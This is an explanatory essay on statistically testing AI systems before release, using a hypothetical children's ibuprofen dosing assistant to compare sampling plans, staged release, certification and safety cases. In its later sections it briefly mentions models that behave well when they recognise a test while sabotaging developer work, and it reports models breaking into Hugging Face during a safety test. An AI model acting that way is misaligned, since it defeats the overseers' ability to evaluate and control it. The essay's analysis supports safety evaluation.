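If a developer submits ten versions of the assistant, each exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, even with fresh questions every time. A regulator can keep this chance to 5% by making each attempt harder than the last, for example by allowing a 2.5% chance of a false pass on the first attempt and 1.25% on the second, halving each time. These chances never add up to more than 5%, however often the developer tries. With no failures allowed, the first attempt would take 3,688 questions and the tenth 9,923. Private rehearsals on other questions don't count as attempts, because they give the model no extra chance at the official test.

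Reusing the same questions is a more serious problem. Suppose the assistant fails on 0.3% of real questions, three times the limit, and the official test finds nine excessive doses. If the developer corrects only those nine answers, the assistant will probably pass the same test, although its failure rate in use will have barely changed. Its chance of passing a test of 2,995 new questions would be about 1 in 8,000.

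Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access. But a question may stop being secret once the tester sends it to the developer's servers. A safer method is to freeze the model and then sample from questions parents send afterwards, since the developer can't have trained it on them.

A pass applies only to the version tested. If the developer updates the assistant every month and uses the larger plan each time, someone has to grade 93,000 answers a year. At a minute per answer, that would take a pharmacist 1,550 hours, or more than three-quarters of a working year. Each update is also another chance for a bad version to pass. If all twelve versions were exactly at the limit, at least one would pass 46% of the time.

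### Releasing in stages

A developer can also collect evidence from real use while few people are exposed. In the plan below, the assistant reaches ten times as many parents only after the evidence supports a failure rate ten times lower.

| Stage | Questions per day | Required limit | Clean answers needed to enter | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Tests before release |
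| Wider release | 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 60 days of the trial |
| Full release | 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 60 days of the wider release |

At every stage, an assistant exactly at the required limit would name one excessive dose every two days on average. If the developer chooses the trial users at random, their questions include the misspellings and foreign bottles that a pharmacist might not have thought of. Volunteers or the company's own staff may ask different questions.

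This plan takes four months and requires grading about 330,000 answers. It also rejects many good models, because it allows no failures. An assistant that fails once in a million answers has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the wider release alone.

After full release, the pharmacist could keep reading 500 random answers a day. Suppose a change in what parents ask raises the failure rate to 1 in 1,000, and the rule is to withdraw the assistant after four excessive doses in 7,750 answers. She would need about eight days to find four excessive doses, and by then the assistant would have given parents about 400. Checking every answer with the dosing program would reveal the problem sooner, as would giving parents an easy way to report mistakes.

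Staged release and monitoring find failures by letting them happen, so they suit mistakes that a pharmacist can correct with a phone call. They don't suit failures where even one occurrence is unacceptable to the developer.

### A certificate modeled on aviation

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a release rule based on sampling for neural networks in general. They follow the example of aviation, which sets a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They separate choosing an acceptable risk from testing whether a system meets it.

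In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variation, ε, that the certificate will cover. For a chat assistant, ε might include changes in formatting and phrasing. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. Because engineers can't derive δ, Levy and Perl want an authority to state it publicly before anyone tests the system.

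The second stage uses two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, which the pair describe for networks that sort inputs into categories. For a network that detects pedestrians, RoMA starts from one image, makes many random variations of it, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label for each variation. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary, and uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a variation would cause an error. gRoMA does this for a random sample of images that the network labels correctly, averages the results, and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality.

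Hoeffding's inequality applies to any n independent values between 0 and 1. The chance that their true average exceeds the average in the sample by t or more is at most

e^(−2nt²)

Setting this equal to the permitted risk of error, α, and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

Levy and Perl say a developer can use this to calculate the sample size needed for δ = 10^-9 at 99% confidence, but they don't give the result. Even if every sampled image had an estimated error probability of zero, the margin t would have to be at most 10^-9. That would require 2.3 × 10^18 images, which would take 73 years to test at a billion images a second.

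Most of this burden comes from the choice of formula. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for values that vary as much as possible, such as an even mix of zeros and ones, so the sample size grows with 1/t². Rare failures vary much less, so the exact formula for counting them needs only about 4.6 billion clean tests for the same limit. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality needs 1.5 million tests, while the exact formula needs 2,995. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

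Their case study is an automatic emergency brake. They divide the total permitted risk among sun glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise:

Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Here ωᵢ is how often condition i occurs. The same idea would work for the ibuprofen assistant. If 5% of questions include a photograph, a regulator could allow a 1% failure rate on those and 0.05% on the rest, for an overall rate just under 0.1%. That gives the developer a clear target for each kind of question, although parents who send photographs would face twenty times the risk that other parents do.

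The case study reports no measurements, so it illustrates the procedure without testing it. It also compares an error probability per altered image with a limit per hour of driving, although a camera takes many images in an hour.

The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from earlier experiments. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. For language models given inputs with random typing errors, it estimated that 94.44% and 93.94% of the altered inputs would leave the result unchanged, and the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. These differences are small for a failure rate of about 6%. But the larger one, 0.17 percentage points, is more than a 0.1% limit and over a million times 10^-9.

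At such low rates, the result depends on the far tail of the fitted curve, where an ordinary-sized sample contains no data. The test for a normal distribution can't check that part of the curve. Scores for language models tested with typing errors often fail the test altogether. When scores fail, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until they pass, or trying every input where that is feasible. They also warn that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to an unsafe system being certified.

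Another gap that matters for a release rule is that gRoMA's average leaves out mistakes on unaltered inputs, because the method starts from inputs that the network already handles correctly. Its certificate therefore bounds how often small changes break a correct answer, not the failure rate in use. It also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range. Levy and Perl list the governance of general-purpose models among the problems they leave open.

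Levy and Perl's separation of the two decisions remains useful without RoMA. An authority could set δ and the mix of inputs, and an auditor could then apply one of the acceptance plans above. They also require a new certificate after any material update or change of use, and a monitor that reacts when conditions leave the certified range. In a car, the monitor would trigger a safe stop. The ibuprofen assistant could pass a question with an unfamiliar photograph to a pharmacist.

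### What the developer should report

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each kind of harm before citing a test with no failures as evidence. These are some possible entries for the smaller plan:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | Excessive dose; ordinary parents, no attackers |
| Unit of testing | One question with one answer |
| Tests and failures | 2,995 and 0 |
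| Upper limit on the failure rate | 0.1% at 95% confidence |
| Likelihood ratio, 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.22 |
| Ratio required for release | 0.01 |
| Strongest claim supported | A model that fails once in 1,000 answers would pass less than 5% of the time |

The required ratio assumes that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, and that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The assistant passes the acceptance plan but falls far short of this ratio. A regulator who accepts 95% confidence is therefore implicitly treating a bad release as less serious, or less likely before testing, than the ratio assumes.

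Other fields cover how strongly results on similar prompts are correlated, how closely the prompts resemble each part of real use, and how results change with rewording or new kinds of attack. In the last field, the developer states whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test to rule out. If so, Kaur wants the developer to name the other evidence it relies on.

She also wants developers to register the harms, sampling method and decision criteria before the test. Her template has no field for the grader's error rates or the exact version of the system, and a release rule would need both.

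### What authorities and developers ask for now

None of the main official requirements sets a numerical failure rate for general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but Levy and Perl point out that it doesn't specify what form the evidence must take. They find no numerical limit in the American NIST risk framework or the Council of Europe's AI treaty either.

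The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should set their own measurable levels of risk, defined mainly by what a model can do, and justify the risks they accept.

In the United States, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls during training and use, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The companies are to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by January 31, 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Those standards could include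 a failure rate, but the published commitments don't require one or set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

The accord also does not specify who may audit or what counts as independent, so Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, but the gap is real. She welcomes a new commercial scheme that retests AI agents every quarter, but if a developer updated its agent monthly, two out of three versions would still reach users between tests.

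The US government also reviews some models before release, but this is voluntary too. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the arrangement gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

Developers' own safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do rather than how often it fails. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the approach that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted by then. The developer lists ways the model could cause harm, designs tasks that stand in for them, and tries to get the model to do those tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer responds, for example by holding back the release until it has dealt with the risk.

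Kaur's review found that the reports accompanying new models seldom give the counts outsiders would need to apply their own limit. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 included rates per 100,000 replies, but the company used them to check its forecasting method, not to set a release limit.

Outside testers may not have the time or access for a large sampling plan. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some had days with a new model instead of weeks, and that several often shared one capped connection. If the cap were 500 questions a day, the 7,750-question plan would take more than two weeks. Companies also give this access voluntarily, so testers have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

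Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, wrote on X that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. The week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test, too early for a release rule to have prevented it.

### A certificate or an argued case

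Supporters of statistical certification want rules about what a system must achieve, not how its developer must manage it. Levy and Perl argue that a certificate contains a claim that others can retest and refute, while a description of a company's procedures doesn't. Certification would also put the burden of proof on developers. Much of that burden now falls on users and on human overseers, who tend to trust automated decisions too readily.

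Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object to treating test results as evidence of safety when nobody has justified the assumptions behind them. They are mainly concerned with tests for dangerous capabilities. Anyone who relies on such a test assumes that the evaluators have thought of every relevant threat, that a model which fails the test task would also fail at the real one, and that the evaluators have brought out everything the model can do. They think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, whose methods experts can study. They see no current way to do so for a model acting on its own, because it might find a way to cause harm that no human considered.

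They would make developers publish their assumptions and justifications, as far as is safe, and have outside experts review them. If the justifications were inadequate, development would have to stop. The developer could still run the tests, but couldn't use them to argue that the model is safe.

The two proposals suit different kinds of failure. Sampling works well for excessive doses because a table can define them, records can supply the mix of questions, and the assistant has no obvious reason to hide its mistakes. Sampling may miss sabotage of the developer's work, because a model that does this may behave well whenever it recognizes a test. Levy and Perl explicitly limit their method to failures that occur naturally and at random.

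They disagree more sharply about what should happen when the assumptions fail. Levy and Perl would mark the affected inputs as uncertified and rely on human oversight and provisional safeguards for them. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development. The milder response seems proportionate for photographs of medicine bottles. It is much harder to defend for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because monitoring could detect the failure only after the damage was done.

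A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can combine sampling with other evidence. Kaur's measure gives a rough estimate of how much other evidence is needed. The 2,995 clean answers provide 2.2 bits of evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%, while the required ratio of 0.01 corresponds to 6.6 bits. The remaining 4.4 bits would have to come from other sources, such as a proof that the dose-checking program works or red-team campaigns with known detection rates. Adding the bits assumes that the sources are independent and bear on the same question.

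Kaur suggests that if there were a calculable limit to the confidence each source could provide, a safety case that claimed more than its sources could jointly provide would be unsound. She isn't sure this would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.
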